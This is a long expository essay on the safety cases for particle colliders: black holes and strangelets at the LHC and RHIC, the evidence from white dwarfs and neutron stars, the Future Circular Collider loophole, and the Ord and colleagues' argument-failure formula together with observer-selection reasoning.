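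The danger from strangelets should shrink as colliders become more powerful. At higher energies, the protons and neutrons from the original nuclei spread over a larger volume, leaving less material in any one place to form a strangelet. Ellis and colleagues therefore expected the LHC to make fewer strangelets than RHIC, if it made any. They estimated about a 1 in 10 trillion chance that the heat of the LHC's lead collisions would produce even one ordinary nucleus with ten protons and neutrons in total during the whole programme. A strangelet of that size should be even harder to make.

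## Combining independent arguments on black holes at the LHC

Strangelets and black holes made by cosmic rays would move faster than those made in a collider, which weakens both the Moon's survival as evidence about strangelets and the Earth's survival as evidence about neutral black holes. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would cross the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second and continue into space. A critic could therefore accept the reviewers' count of cosmic rays and still doubt that the LHC was safe.

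Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered this by accepting, for the sake of argument, the critics' premises that black holes never evaporate and carry no electric charge, although they thought both very unlikely. They then asked whether such black holes would already have destroyed something that astronomers can still see. According to Nautilus' *Outsmarting the CERNageddon*, Mangano chose neutron stars because they are dense enough to stop whatever hits them, and then called Giddings. The finished paper relies mostly on white dwarfs, which are less dense but easier to use as evidence.

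### What danger would require

For a black hole from the LHC to destroy the Earth, all of the following would have to be true:

- Gravity is strong at the LHC's energy. In the standard theory, two particles need about 10¹⁹ GeV to form a black hole, some 700 trillion times what the LHC supplies. Peskin, in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, explains how extra dimensions could reduce this. With n of them, the pull of gravity at short range grows as 1/r²⁺ⁿ when the distance r shrinks, instead of as 1/r².
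- The black hole does not evaporate.
- It loses its electric charge.
- It moves slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it, which means below about 11 kilometres per second. Giddings and Mangano calculated that most would escape, but assumed that some would not.
- It consumes the planet before the Sun dies, in roughly five billion years.

The CERN Scientific Policy Committee described the conditions on extra dimensions, evaporation and charge as "increasingly unlikely".

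### Why a black hole should decay

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate. Quantum theory implies that pairs of particles form near the edge, or horizon, of a black hole. One particle can fall in while the other escapes and carries energy away. Small black holes radiate fastest, and one made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

Nobody has observed Hawking radiation, because known black holes are far too large to emit a detectable amount. Giddings and Mangano also conceded that Hawking's original derivation relies on assumptions that are apparently invalid. Other physicists have reached the same result in several ways that avoid those assumptions.

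A more general argument for decay does not involve Hawking's calculation. In quantum theory, an object can decay unless some conserved quantity prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks has no conserved quantity that ordinary matter lacks, so it should be able to turn back into quarks. Mangano raised doubts about even this argument in a later talk, *Black Holes at the LHC*. He asked how anyone knows that the usual rules hold when gravity is strong, and noted that physicists still do not understand what happens to information when a black hole evaporates. The safety calculation therefore uses neither argument for decay.

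### Why a stable black hole should be stopped

Most black holes at the LHC would start out charged because they would form from electrically charged quarks. Physicists have measured how charged particles lose energy in matter, and the loss does not depend on what is inside the particle. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop ones with masses well over 100 TeV. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that if the LHC could make stable charged black holes, billions of them would already have collected inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect.

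A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge. It could do so through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of oppositely charged particles and the black hole absorbs the ones that cancel its charge. This mechanism relies on principles very close to those behind Hawking radiation, and nobody has a consistent theory in which one works and the other does not. Giddings and Mangano could identify only one relevant difference, which is that Schwinger pairs form outside the horizon while Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself. Some unknown feature of horizons might conceivably prevent evaporation but not the loss of charge.

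The reviewers disagreed about what would happen to the charge later. Ellis and colleagues expected a growing black hole to become positive, because it would absorb heavy protons more readily than light electrons. Mangano, playing devil's advocate, suggested that an electron would accompany each proton and keep the black hole neutral. The disagreement matters little for safety, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would have to lose its charge almost immediately to pass through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, in which every black hole is neutral.

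### How fast a neutral one would grow

The rate at which a black hole gains mass is

growth rate = π × r² × ρ × v

where ρ is the density of the surrounding matter, v is the speed at which the matter and the black hole meet, and r is the capture radius, the distance from which the black hole can pull matter in. If it absorbed only what ran into its horizon, Mangano calculated, it would need at least ten trillion years to grow to a dangerous size inside the Earth. It can be a threat only if its gravity reaches far beyond the horizon. At those distances the ordinary physics of atoms and fluids governs the process, so physicists can calculate the growth without knowing what happens inside a black hole.

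While the capture radius is smaller than an atom, the black hole has to pull each nucleus away from the electric forces that hold it in place. Once the radius is larger than an atom, whole atoms fall in together, and matter flows in like a fluid.

The extra dimensions make gravity strong only at short range. Beyond a crossover distance of a few times their size, gravity is ordinary, and the ordinary gravity of such a small object is extremely weak. The black hole therefore grows far more slowly once it has to draw in matter from beyond that distance.

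Whether this happens soon enough depends on whether the crossover distance is above or below about 20 nanometres, roughly 100 times the width of an atom. At 20 nanometres, each of the last two phases of growth inside the Earth takes about three billion years, so together they outlast the Sun. A smaller crossover distance slows growth further. With a much larger one, the black hole could consume the Earth in a geologically short time.

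For a black hole inside the Earth, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest growth they could justify. They treated rock as a freely flowing fluid and assumed that the black hole swallowed every captured nucleus whole, always moved at the maximum speed at which the Earth could hold it, and passed through its earliest phase instantly. For stars, they assumed the slowest growth they could justify. For example, where they did not know the capture radius during the transition between the two kinds of gravity, they used its smallest value. The table gives the results.

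| Extra dimensions | Time to consume the Earth | Time to destroy a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly curved and as large as experiments allowed | At least 300,000 years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 2 | At least tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 3 | At least 6 to 80 billion years, depending on the black hole's mass | At most 80 million years (white dwarf) |
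| 4 to 7 | At least about 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

### The evidence from white dwarfs

A white dwarf is the remnant of a burnt-out star, with about the mass of the Sun in a body the size of the Earth. A cubic centimetre from its centre can weigh ten tonnes. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would have to travel through roughly three million kilometres of rock before it slowed down appreciably, so the Earth cannot stop it, but a white dwarf is dense enough to do so.

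Giddings and Mangano compared the matter along a star's diameter with the amount needed to stop the heaviest black hole the LHC could make, at 14 TeV. With two extra dimensions, a white dwarf of the Sun's mass contains twice the necessary amount. With three, a white dwarf has to be about 10% heavier than the Sun to contain enough. They left out the slowing from deflecting nearby particles, and assumed that the black hole kept all the energy it absorbed, which makes it harder to stop.

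The white dwarf argument also depends on cosmic rays making enough black holes. The main uncertainty is what cosmic rays consist of, because iron nuclei make far fewer black holes than protons with the same energy. Giddings and Mangano found that even if all cosmic rays were iron, a suitable white dwarf would have trapped more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.

Strong magnetic fields can reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays, so only white dwarfs with weak fields count as evidence. Giddings and Mangano listed eight that were heavy enough, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years, inferred from how far the stars had cooled. The oldest, WD2159-754, is weaker evidence than it appears because another measurement gave it a lower mass. WD1236-495 has 1.1 times the Sun's mass and is at least about a billion years old.

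In comparable conditions, a black hole would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth. The survival of white dwarfs rules out stable, neutral black holes for any crossover distance above about 1.5 nanometres. This includes every case in which the Earth might be in danger, since those all have crossover distances above 20 nanometres. Between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, the black hole's slow growth is a separate reason to think the Earth is safe.

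### What neutron stars add

In 2008, the CERN Scientific Policy Committee wrote that the conclusion from white dwarfs was "entirely valid for the LHC" but would need further work for much more powerful colliders. It thought neutron stars could supply a strong argument at higher energies, once physicists had confirmed some "highly plausible" properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos. The committee considered natural collisions sufficient to rule out vacuum decay at any future accelerator.

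A neutron star is so dense that it would stop a neutral black hole within a fraction of a millimetre, however many extra dimensions there are. But its magnetic field is at least several hundred times stronger than those of the chosen white dwarfs, and few cosmic rays reach the surface with enough energy to make a black hole. Giddings and Mangano found two ways around this problem.

Many neutron stars orbit a companion star. Cosmic rays could make black holes in the companion, and the neutral black holes would pass through the neutron star's magnetic field unaffected. Over a billion years, the neutron star in a typical system gets as much exposure as it would from two million years of cosmic rays arriving from every direction. If protons made up only a tenth of the cosmic rays, about ten of the heaviest black holes would have hit the neutron star in that time, but there might have been none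 if nearly all cosmic rays were heavy nuclei.

Neutrinos are neutral particles that also pass through magnetic fields. Theory predicts that the most energetic cosmic rays produce them when they hit the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Even with cautious assumptions, these neutrinos should make more than 5,000 black holes in a neutron star every million years. As of 2008, however, nobody had detected such neutrinos, and in some theories of extra dimensions they might interact too weakly with quarks to make black holes.

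Physicists have since confirmed only part of this. When Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) wrote *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, the composition of the most energetic cosmic rays was still uncertain, so they calculated results for several proportions of protons. They wanted to see a flow of neutrinos above 100,000 TeV, but the most energetic neutrino recorded by then was below 10,000 TeV. Physicists have since recorded KM3-230213A, the most energetic neutrino ever detected, according to IFLScience's *Black Holes, Weird Particles, and False Vacuum Decay*. This supports the prediction that extremely energetic neutrinos occur in nature, but a single event is weak evidence of how many hit a neutron star.

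The LHC's own results have done more to settle whether it is safe. In 2008, experiments had not ruled out that gravity becomes strong at energies as low as 1 TeV. By 2016, they had raised that limit to 3.5 TeV. Giddings and Mangano assumed that the lightest black hole would have a mass three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, which now means at least 10.5 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov assumed that a black hole captures between 50% and 70% of the energy of the colliding particles, so even a collision that used all of the LHC's 14 TeV would produce one of at most 9.8 TeV. On these figures, the LHC probably cannot make such black holes.

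### The proposed Future Circular Collider

CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider (FCC) could eventually collide protons at 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's energy. The first machine in the tunnel would collide particles at much lower energy. A CERN physicist interviewed in Scientia's *CERN's Future Circular Collider* described the next step as an electron–positron collider for studying the Higgs boson, with a machine for the highest energies to follow in the same tunnel. This leaves plenty of time to study the risk from the proton collider.

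Sokolov and Pshirkov examined the safety of a 100 TeV collider, as the 2008 reviewers had done for the LHC, after a physicist raised the question at a scientific meeting. They worked at the same Moscow institute as Tkachev, a member of CERN's 2008 assessment group. They also checked some of the earlier calculations. Giddings and Mangano had simplified their estimate of how many black holes the Earth would trap by assuming that all the black holes had the same mass. Sokolov and Pshirkov found that this simplification would miss 30% to 50% of the trapped black holes. The mistake did not affect the earlier conclusion, which already assumed that the Earth would trap some.

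The new result is reassuring for charged black holes. White dwarfs would stop any that a 100 TeV collider could make. At least one black hole would have formed and lodged in a typical white dwarf even if only about one in 70,000 of the relevant cosmic rays were protons, and observatories have found a much larger share.

With two extra dimensions, the survival of white dwarfs rules out neutral black holes only if gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV, but the collider could make them for any value up to about 14 TeV. The heavier black holes between those values would pass through a white dwarf. Better data on cosmic rays would barely raise the limit, which would reach only 7.4 TeV even if every cosmic ray were a proton. Neutron stars could stop these black holes, but the estimates that Sokolov and Pshirkov considered reliable reach only 4.1 to 5.4 TeV, depending on the proportion of cosmic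 rays that are protons.

They called this gap a "loophole" and suggested that astronomers might close it by measuring the flow of extremely energetic neutrinos, or by finding old neutron stars in the Central Molecular Zone, a region of dense gas near the centre of our galaxy where cosmic rays have many targets. The neutron stars known there in 2016 were at most about 100,000 years old, too young to be useful.

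The loophole is a gap in the astronomical evidence and does not suggest that the FCC would be dangerous. A black hole in the uncovered range would still have to avoid evaporating and somehow lose its charge. It would then need more than two million years to consume the Earth, according to Sokolov and Pshirkov's formulas. But the safety case for the FCC currently depends more on theory than the case for the LHC did. Peskin anticipated this in 2008, noting that physicists have little experience of cosmic-ray collisions above 100 TeV. In 2019, a critic on the Lifeboat Foundation's website also considered the white-dwarf argument weaker at FCC energies and expected CERN to publish a new analysis during the project's development.

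### When the layers are independent

If danger requires conditions A, B and C, its probability is

P(danger) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Suppose each of three conditions for a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is 1 in a million if they are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if a single mistake in physics would make them all true. Giddings and Mangano did not assign probabilities to their conditions, but we can use the same reasoning to identify which of their safety arguments add protection beyond the others.

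Mangano called the conditions "independently-unlikely", but evaporation and charge are not quite independent, and their connection strengthens the case for safety. Black holes would be dangerous only if Hawking radiation failed while the Schwinger mechanism worked. The two rely on such similar principles that a discovery that overturned one would probably overturn the other. Stable black holes would then keep their charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have been collecting them for billions of years.

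The calculations for the Earth and for white dwarfs use the same theory of how matter falls into a black hole, so an error in it would affect both. In many cases the effects would offset each other. If black holes grow faster than the theory predicts, they would destroy the Earth sooner, but they should also have destroyed white dwarfs sooner, which makes the survival of white dwarfs stronger evidence of safety.

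A mistake would be more serious if it made growth in stars look faster than it is without doing the same for the Earth. Giddings and Mangano examined one possible source of such a mistake, the Eddington limit. Infalling matter heats up and radiates, and the pressure of this radiation can hold back the matter behind it. Mangano acknowledged that a strong effect of this kind in dense stars would have spoiled the argument. He and Giddings concluded that the stars are too opaque for the radiation to escape and push matter back, and that any such limit would be even more likely to apply in the Earth. They could not completely rule out some other process that would slow growth in a white dwarf.

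An error in special relativity could undermine several of the safety arguments at once. Peskin mentions a model in which black holes do not radiate, but it requires violating a basic symmetry of special relativity. Physicists also use special relativity to work out which cosmic rays match the LHC's collisions. If it failed at these energies, black holes might be stable and the evidence from the Sun, white dwarfs and neutron stars might no longer apply. However, special relativity is very well tested. The committee noted that it agrees with cosmic-ray data at more than ten times the equivalent of the LHC's energy, and Peskin considered a violation at the LHC's energy completely excluded.

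Counting layers of protection can also overstate safety in the cases that matter most. Slow growth protects the Earth only when the crossover distance is below about 20 nanometres. Above that distance, white dwarfs provide the only astronomical evidence against neutral black holes that the committee regarded as settled. If the white dwarf calculation were wrong, the safety case at those distances would depend on the theory of decay and charge, the LHC's apparent inability to make black holes, and the less certain evidence from neutron stars.

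## Allowing for the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Readers cannot tell from the figures in a safety argument, such as the white dwarf calculation, whether the argument contains a serious mistake. A physicist who calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth assumes that the physics and arithmetic are right. The chance of *argument failure*, meaning a serious error in a safety argument's theory, model or calculation, may be much higher than one in a billion.

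Ord and colleagues, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expressed this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A argument failure. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The vertical bar means "given". A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe given that its argument is sound. It leaves out the error term, P(X|¬A) × P(¬A), which is the chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens.

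Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. We think disaster is very unlikely even if the argument is wrong, so we give that a one-in-1,000 chance too. Multiplying the two gives an error term of one in a million. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, P(X|A) would be zero, but the error term would still be one in a million.

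The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny. An error term of one in 100,000 would raise a 10% risk only to 10.001%, but it would double a risk of 0.001%. A mistake could also have made the reported risk too high, and for moderate risks, errors in the two directions might roughly cancel. They don't cancel when the reported risk is one in a billion, because the true risk could be much higher but at most one in a billion lower.

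### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model of the particular case (where the asteroid is, how fast it is moving, which other planets to include) and a calculation that works out the result. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

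where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. "Adequate" is a weaker demand than "true". Newton's theory of gravity is false in detail but good enough for most asteroids.

The history of science has examples of all three errors. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory failed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating the Earth. The designers of Castle Bravo knew the nuclear theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software supplied imperial units to another that expected metric ones.

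Errors of theory are the hardest to guard against, since everyone in the field may share them. In *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a Uehiro Centre blog post from before the LHC started, Ord noted that physicists in the late nineteenth century would have seen no chance of an experiment curving space and time. Physicists today at least know that their theories are incomplete, because relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together. Ord thought this made official probabilities for the LHC less trustworthy, since it was built to explore physics that nobody fully understood.

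### Error rates borrowed from medicine

Ord and colleagues estimated P(¬A) mainly from medical evidence. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in every 100,000. One team estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For arithmetic errors, Ord and colleagues used studies of hospital drug charts, which suggest that staff get about 1% to 2% of doses wrong. They reasoned that people who assess catastrophic risks are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and estimated about one error per 1,000 simple calculations.

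These rates are a poor guide to errors in physics. More than a third of retractions follow misconduct rather than honest error, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff have to get a dose right on the day, whereas physicists can spend months checking a calculation and then publish it for others to criticize. Ord and colleagues admit that the hard sciences may be less prone to error, and that nobody has reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments.

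Which errors should count is also unclear. Another study they cite found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, mostly from rounding or copying. Johnson uses this figure and the one on retractions to suggest that the LHC's safety assessment has roughly a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of being in error. But a rounding slip would not have undermined the LHC's safety case. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a suitable white dwarf should have trapped more than 5,000 black holes, and one would have been enough to destroy it, so only a large mistake that understated the risk would matter. Anyone who counts small slips as argument failure has to lower P(X|¬A), because small slips hardly ever conceal a disaster.

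The same caution applies to their best-known example. They counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues, which used supernovae to limit the risk from strangelets at RHIC. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

This is more than a million times the paper's bound of 2 in a billion per year. However, 0.3% is the chance of any error in the argument, and many errors would only change the bound. For instance, if Dar and colleagues had overestimated the number of strangelets in space tenfold, their bound would be ten times higher, but still small.

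### The calculation for the LHC

Ord and colleagues then turned the formula round. Instead of guessing the risk from the LHC, they asked how small the error term would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. The world had about 6.5 billion people at the time, so if society will tolerate a given number of expected deaths,

P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ tolerated deaths ÷ 6.5 billion

Their illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires an error term below 1.5 in 10 million. They thought it would be very bold to put the chance that a safety argument is wrong much below 1 in 1,000. Even if that chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability of catastrophe given a wrong argument, P(X|¬A), has to be below 0.15%.

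They thought it overly bold to go that low without a substantive argument, and they could find no plausible set of numbers that met the limit without one. They objected that nobody had estimated the missing quantities, and they wanted an interdisciplinary group to do so because the work required expertise beyond theoretical physics. They did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous.

### The evidence of our own survival

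Ord and colleagues pointed to RHIC as proof that expert safety arguments do fail. Jaffe and colleagues had dismissed vacuum decay on the grounds that natural collisions had never set it off within our past light cone, since we would not exist if they had. This is true, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom imagined a universe in which vacuum decay destroys a typical region every 10,000 years. A few regions would escape for billions of years by luck. Any observers would live in those regions and, like us, look back on a long, quiet history. Only worlds that survive have observers, so a planet's inhabitants cannot infer from their own survival that planets are safe. This bias is called *observer selection*.

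For disasters that destroy one body at a time, the remedy is to look at bodies whose loss we would have survived. If Mars had collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, astronomers would detect its pull on other planets but see no planet there. None of the Solar System's eight planets has collapsed this way in 4.6 billion years. Many stars have lasted more than ten billion years, which is even stronger evidence.

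Vacuum decay needs a different approach, because a bubble travelling at nearly the speed of light would kill us as soon as we could see it. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles were common, few regions would last long enough to form planets so late, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom started with an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t after the Big Bang, and multiplied it by the chance that a region had survived until then,

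chance of surviving = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average time between catastrophes at any one place. The smaller τ is, the more of a fluke the Earth's late formation becomes. They ruled out values below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Natural catastrophes of this kind therefore strike a given place less than about once per billion years. From the Brookhaven report they took it that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator, which gave a bound of one in a trillion per year on the risk from accelerators.

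That December, Kent (2005) called the reasoning fundamentally mistaken in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. A strangelet that passes through a region before any planet exists there does no harm, so the date of the Earth's formation doesn't show how common dangerous strangelets are. Kent withdrew the comment two days later. In a version of their paper with the same date as the withdrawal, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay, where the reasoning works because a bubble destroys a region whether or not it contains planets yet.

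Kent had also challenged the factor of 1,000. He wrote that, on cautious enough assumptions, the Brookhaven evidence showed only that accelerators were at least ten times less dangerous than nature, which would weaken the bound to one in ten billion per year. The withdrawal also covered this objection, although the objection does not depend on the dispute about planets. It is a serious objection for strangelets, where the bounds vary greatly with the assumptions, but weaker for vacuum decay, because natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by far more than 1,000 to one.

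Ord and colleagues stressed that RHIC ran for five years before anyone fixed this flaw in its safety report. The flaw weakened the report's argument only slightly. Jaffe and colleagues had assumed that natural collisions started no bubbles in our past, over about 14 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's rate allows for about a dozen in that time, so the Brookhaven bound for gold nuclei weakens roughly tenfold, from 2 in 10²⁶ to 2 in 10²⁵. The flaw hardly affected the lunar evidence on strangelets, because people could probably have lived on Earth under a Moon made of strange matter. In 2008 Ellis and colleagues still argued from "the continued existence of the Universe" that the LHC could not trigger vacuum decay, without correcting for observer selection.

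### The changing case on black holes

Physicists have given several different reasons for thinking that colliders are safe from black holes. In 1999, Jaffe and colleagues argued that RHIC could not make one. They measured the strength of gravity in a collision by

k = 2GM / Rc²

where G is Newton's constant, M is the mass equivalent to the collision's energy and R is the size of the region containing it. A black hole forms when k reaches 1. They put M at 10,000 GeV and R at 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, and reported that k was 10⁻²². Those inputs actually give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so the published figure is tens of billions of times too high. This is an error of calculation in an official safety report, and a harmless one, since it exaggerated the danger and still left gravity hopelessly weak.

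The theoretical error was more serious. The formula assumes that gravity keeps its ordinary strength at very short distances. Jaffe and colleagues added that even for more powerful accelerators, a related measure of gravity would not come close to 1 in "the foreseeable future". Wilczek had relied on similar assumptions in his letter to *Scientific American*. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that advances in string theory later undermined these assumptions.

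The prediction about the foreseeable future stood for about two years. In 2001 Giddings and Thomas, in *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories*, calculated that if extra dimensions made gravity strong at around 1 TeV, two particles in the LHC would form a black hole whenever they passed close enough to fall within its horizon. Giddings estimated that the LHC might make one every second, and two other physicists reached similar conclusions. None of them was raising an alarm. Giddings and Thomas expected each black hole to evaporate at once in a spray of dozens of particles, and were excited to study the debris.

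The LHC Safety Study Group therefore needed a new reason to think the machine was safe. In *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) accepted that black holes would form if the new theories were right, and based their safety argument on the black holes evaporating by Hawking radiation. According to Johnson, the mathematician Adam Helfer argued the same year that the prediction of Hawking radiation relied on "dubious assumptions". Most physicists ignored that, but in 2004 William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Unruh later said that critics of the LHC had missed his point, and that physics would have to be "really, really" weird for black holes not to evaporate. By 2008 CERN also had the evidence from white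 dwarfs.

Johnson argues that physicists offered each argument as beyond doubt and quietly dropped it when someone found a weakness. This criticism is fair to the tone of the reports but too harsh on their substance. Ellis and colleagues did not drop Hawking radiation in 2008. They still expected any black holes to decay before reaching the walls of the detector, and used the stars as a backup argument. The 1999 conclusion about RHIC also remained sound. By 2001 experiments had shown that gravity was not strong below about 800 GeV in a typical version of the new theories, while RHIC's collisions supply only 200 GeV for each pair of protons or neutrons. But Jaffe and colleagues were wrong to extend their confidence to machines they had not been asked to review.

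At least three of the handful of collider safety arguments made between 1983 and 2003 needed repair: the inference from our own survival, the first lunar bounds and the claim that accelerators could not make black holes. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for a single argument therefore looks too low to use in the formula. But none of the repairs changed a verdict, which suggests that most argument failures are harmless.

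### The danger if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues concede that we have "very little idea" what value to give P(X|¬A), and the historical record cannot supply one. Showing from experience alone that fewer than 0.15% of argument failures end in catastrophe would require about 2,000 failed safety arguments with no disaster among them, and physicists have produced only a few. Observer selection makes even this evidence unreliable, because nobody would be left to record a failure that destroyed the world.

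Estimates of P(X|¬A) therefore have to come from physics. As Jaffe and colleagues said of the loopholes in their strangelet bounds, an argument can fail without creating a danger. If the white dwarf calculation were wrong, a disaster would still require strong gravity at the LHC's energy and a black hole that lost its charge but did not evaporate. If, for illustration, the chance of all this is one in a million and the chance of argument failure is 1 in 10,000, the error term is one in ten billion, well within the limit that Ord and colleagues used.

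This seems a good answer when the mistake is confined to one part of the safety case. It is weaker if several parts rely on the mistaken theory, because then the other conditions may no longer be unlikely. Evidence from nature helps because stars follow the true laws of physics, whatever those are. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the paper on the formula, commented under Ord's blog post that a direct calculation from current theory is fully exposed to errors in that theory. He considered limits inferred from astronomical observations less exposed, though they can suffer from observer selection.

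Ord and colleagues also treated the LHC somewhat inconsistently. They praised Giddings and Mangano for combining separate arguments about decay, charge and stars, so that each covers a gap left by the others. Yet they gave the safety case as a whole a failure rate typical of a single argument. They could reply that they were open to a lower figure and that it was up to CERN to justify one. Nobody at CERN published such an estimate.

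Johnson says physicists came closest to giving odds of a disaster in a talk that Mangano gave in Oxford in 2008. Mangano said that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance of a particular white dwarf having survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰. This is the chance of seeing the star if the danger were real and the calculation correct, not the chance of a disaster. A number that small is useful only for showing that luck cannot explain the star's survival. If the safety case is wrong, the cause is almost certainly a mistake in the reasoning.

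Contrary to critics' worries, the method would not forbid everything, down to dropping a pencil. The error term is the product of two probabilities, and for a pencil P(X|¬A) (the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong) is negligible. The method also does not imply that very small probabilities are unknowable. Lottery companies routinely calculate them and would go bankrupt if they were often wrong, but they can test their calculations against millions of tickets.

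Ord and colleagues also applied the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In the first example, the risk is then

0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million ≈ one in ten million

which is still about 100 times the reported figure. Their reasoning is sound, but it doesn't make the original guesses of 1 in 1,000 any better. The formula is most useful for showing where further work would help. Physicists can lower P(¬A) by having others repeat the calculations independently, by finding separate arguments for the same conclusion, and by testing the theory on events that are smaller and more common than the feared one.

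### Years of safe running

RHIC ran for 25 years and the LHC has collided protons for well over a decade, without any visible harm. This is weaker evidence of safety than most people would assume. By the rule for the office worker and her lift, 25 safe years show only that the risk was below about 12% per year. The bounds from cosmic rays are billions of times tighter. For disasters that would kill everyone at once, observer selection undermines even the 12% bound, because nobody would have survived to report a different result.

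An experiment's safe operation so far is almost no evidence against a slow disaster. A stable black hole made in the LHC's first year could still be inside the Earth and far too small to notice. Giddings and Mangano calculated that, with one extra dimension, it would need at least 300,000 years to consume the planet. A few predictions were faster. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist who campaigned against the LHC, calculated that the world might end slightly more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. The LHC reached 13 of its planned 14 TeV in 2015, so a black hole that formed then and grew at Rössler's rate would have consumed the Earth several years ago.

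The collision data are much better evidence than survival alone, because they test parts of the safety argument. In 2008, Ellis and colleagues noted that 1,000 collisions between lead nuclei would be enough for a first test of the theory that strangelets would melt in the heat, and that this test would be among the first analyses of the heavy-nuclei data. The search for extra dimensions has also helped, because each energy at which gravity proves to be weak rules out some of the black holes that the LHC might have made. These results lower the chance that the safety argument for the LHC is wrong, but they offer much less assurance about a collider with seven times the energy, which would again operate beyond the tested range.

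## Deciding how small the risk must be

Jaffe and colleagues calculated from the Moon's survival that the chance of a strangelet disaster at RHIC was at most 2 in 100 billion, or at most 1 in 100,000 if only collisions at RHIC's own energy count. A laboratory director can't use either figure to decide whether to switch the machine on until someone has said how large a chance of destroying the Earth is acceptable. None of the collider reviews from 1999 to 2008 named such a limit, either beforehand or in its report. Kent wrote in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that nobody seemed ever to have seriously examined the question.

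Some reviewers called their bounds safe anyway, which implied very loose limits on risk. In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the bound from supernovae was 100 million times below the value required for RHIC's safety. At that value, RHIC would make an average of one dangerous strangelet during its lifetime, and would probably destroy the Earth. Dar and colleagues wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their bound allowed up to a 2 in 100 million chance of disaster in each ten-year run. Over 500 million years, or 50 million such runs, the expected number of disasters could be as high as one. Kent pointed this out to them in January 2000.

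### Expected deaths

Kent judged a bound on the risk by supposing that the true risk was exactly that high and asking whether one would still run the experiment. If not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough, although other arguments might be. He measured the stakes in expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

Multiplying the main bound from supernovae, 2 in 100 million, by a population of 6 billion gives 120 expected deaths. The weakest of the revised lunar bounds gives 60,000, and the strongest gives about one-eighth of a death. These figures are upper limits, and Kent thought that the true risk from RHIC was exactly zero if current theory is correct.

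Kent used two principles to compare a tiny chance of killing everyone with a certainty of killing a few. One is that losing many lives is at least proportionally worse than losing one. The other is that people generally dislike gambling with large losses, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. Together they imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. Kent was sure that RHIC would never have won political approval if, for example, a radiation hazard had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. He guessed that most people would set the limit at around ten certain deaths or fewer. He would call the risk negligible only if expected deaths were well below one, which requires a probability of catastrophe well below 1.6 in 10 billion.

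### Two versions of the Brookhaven report

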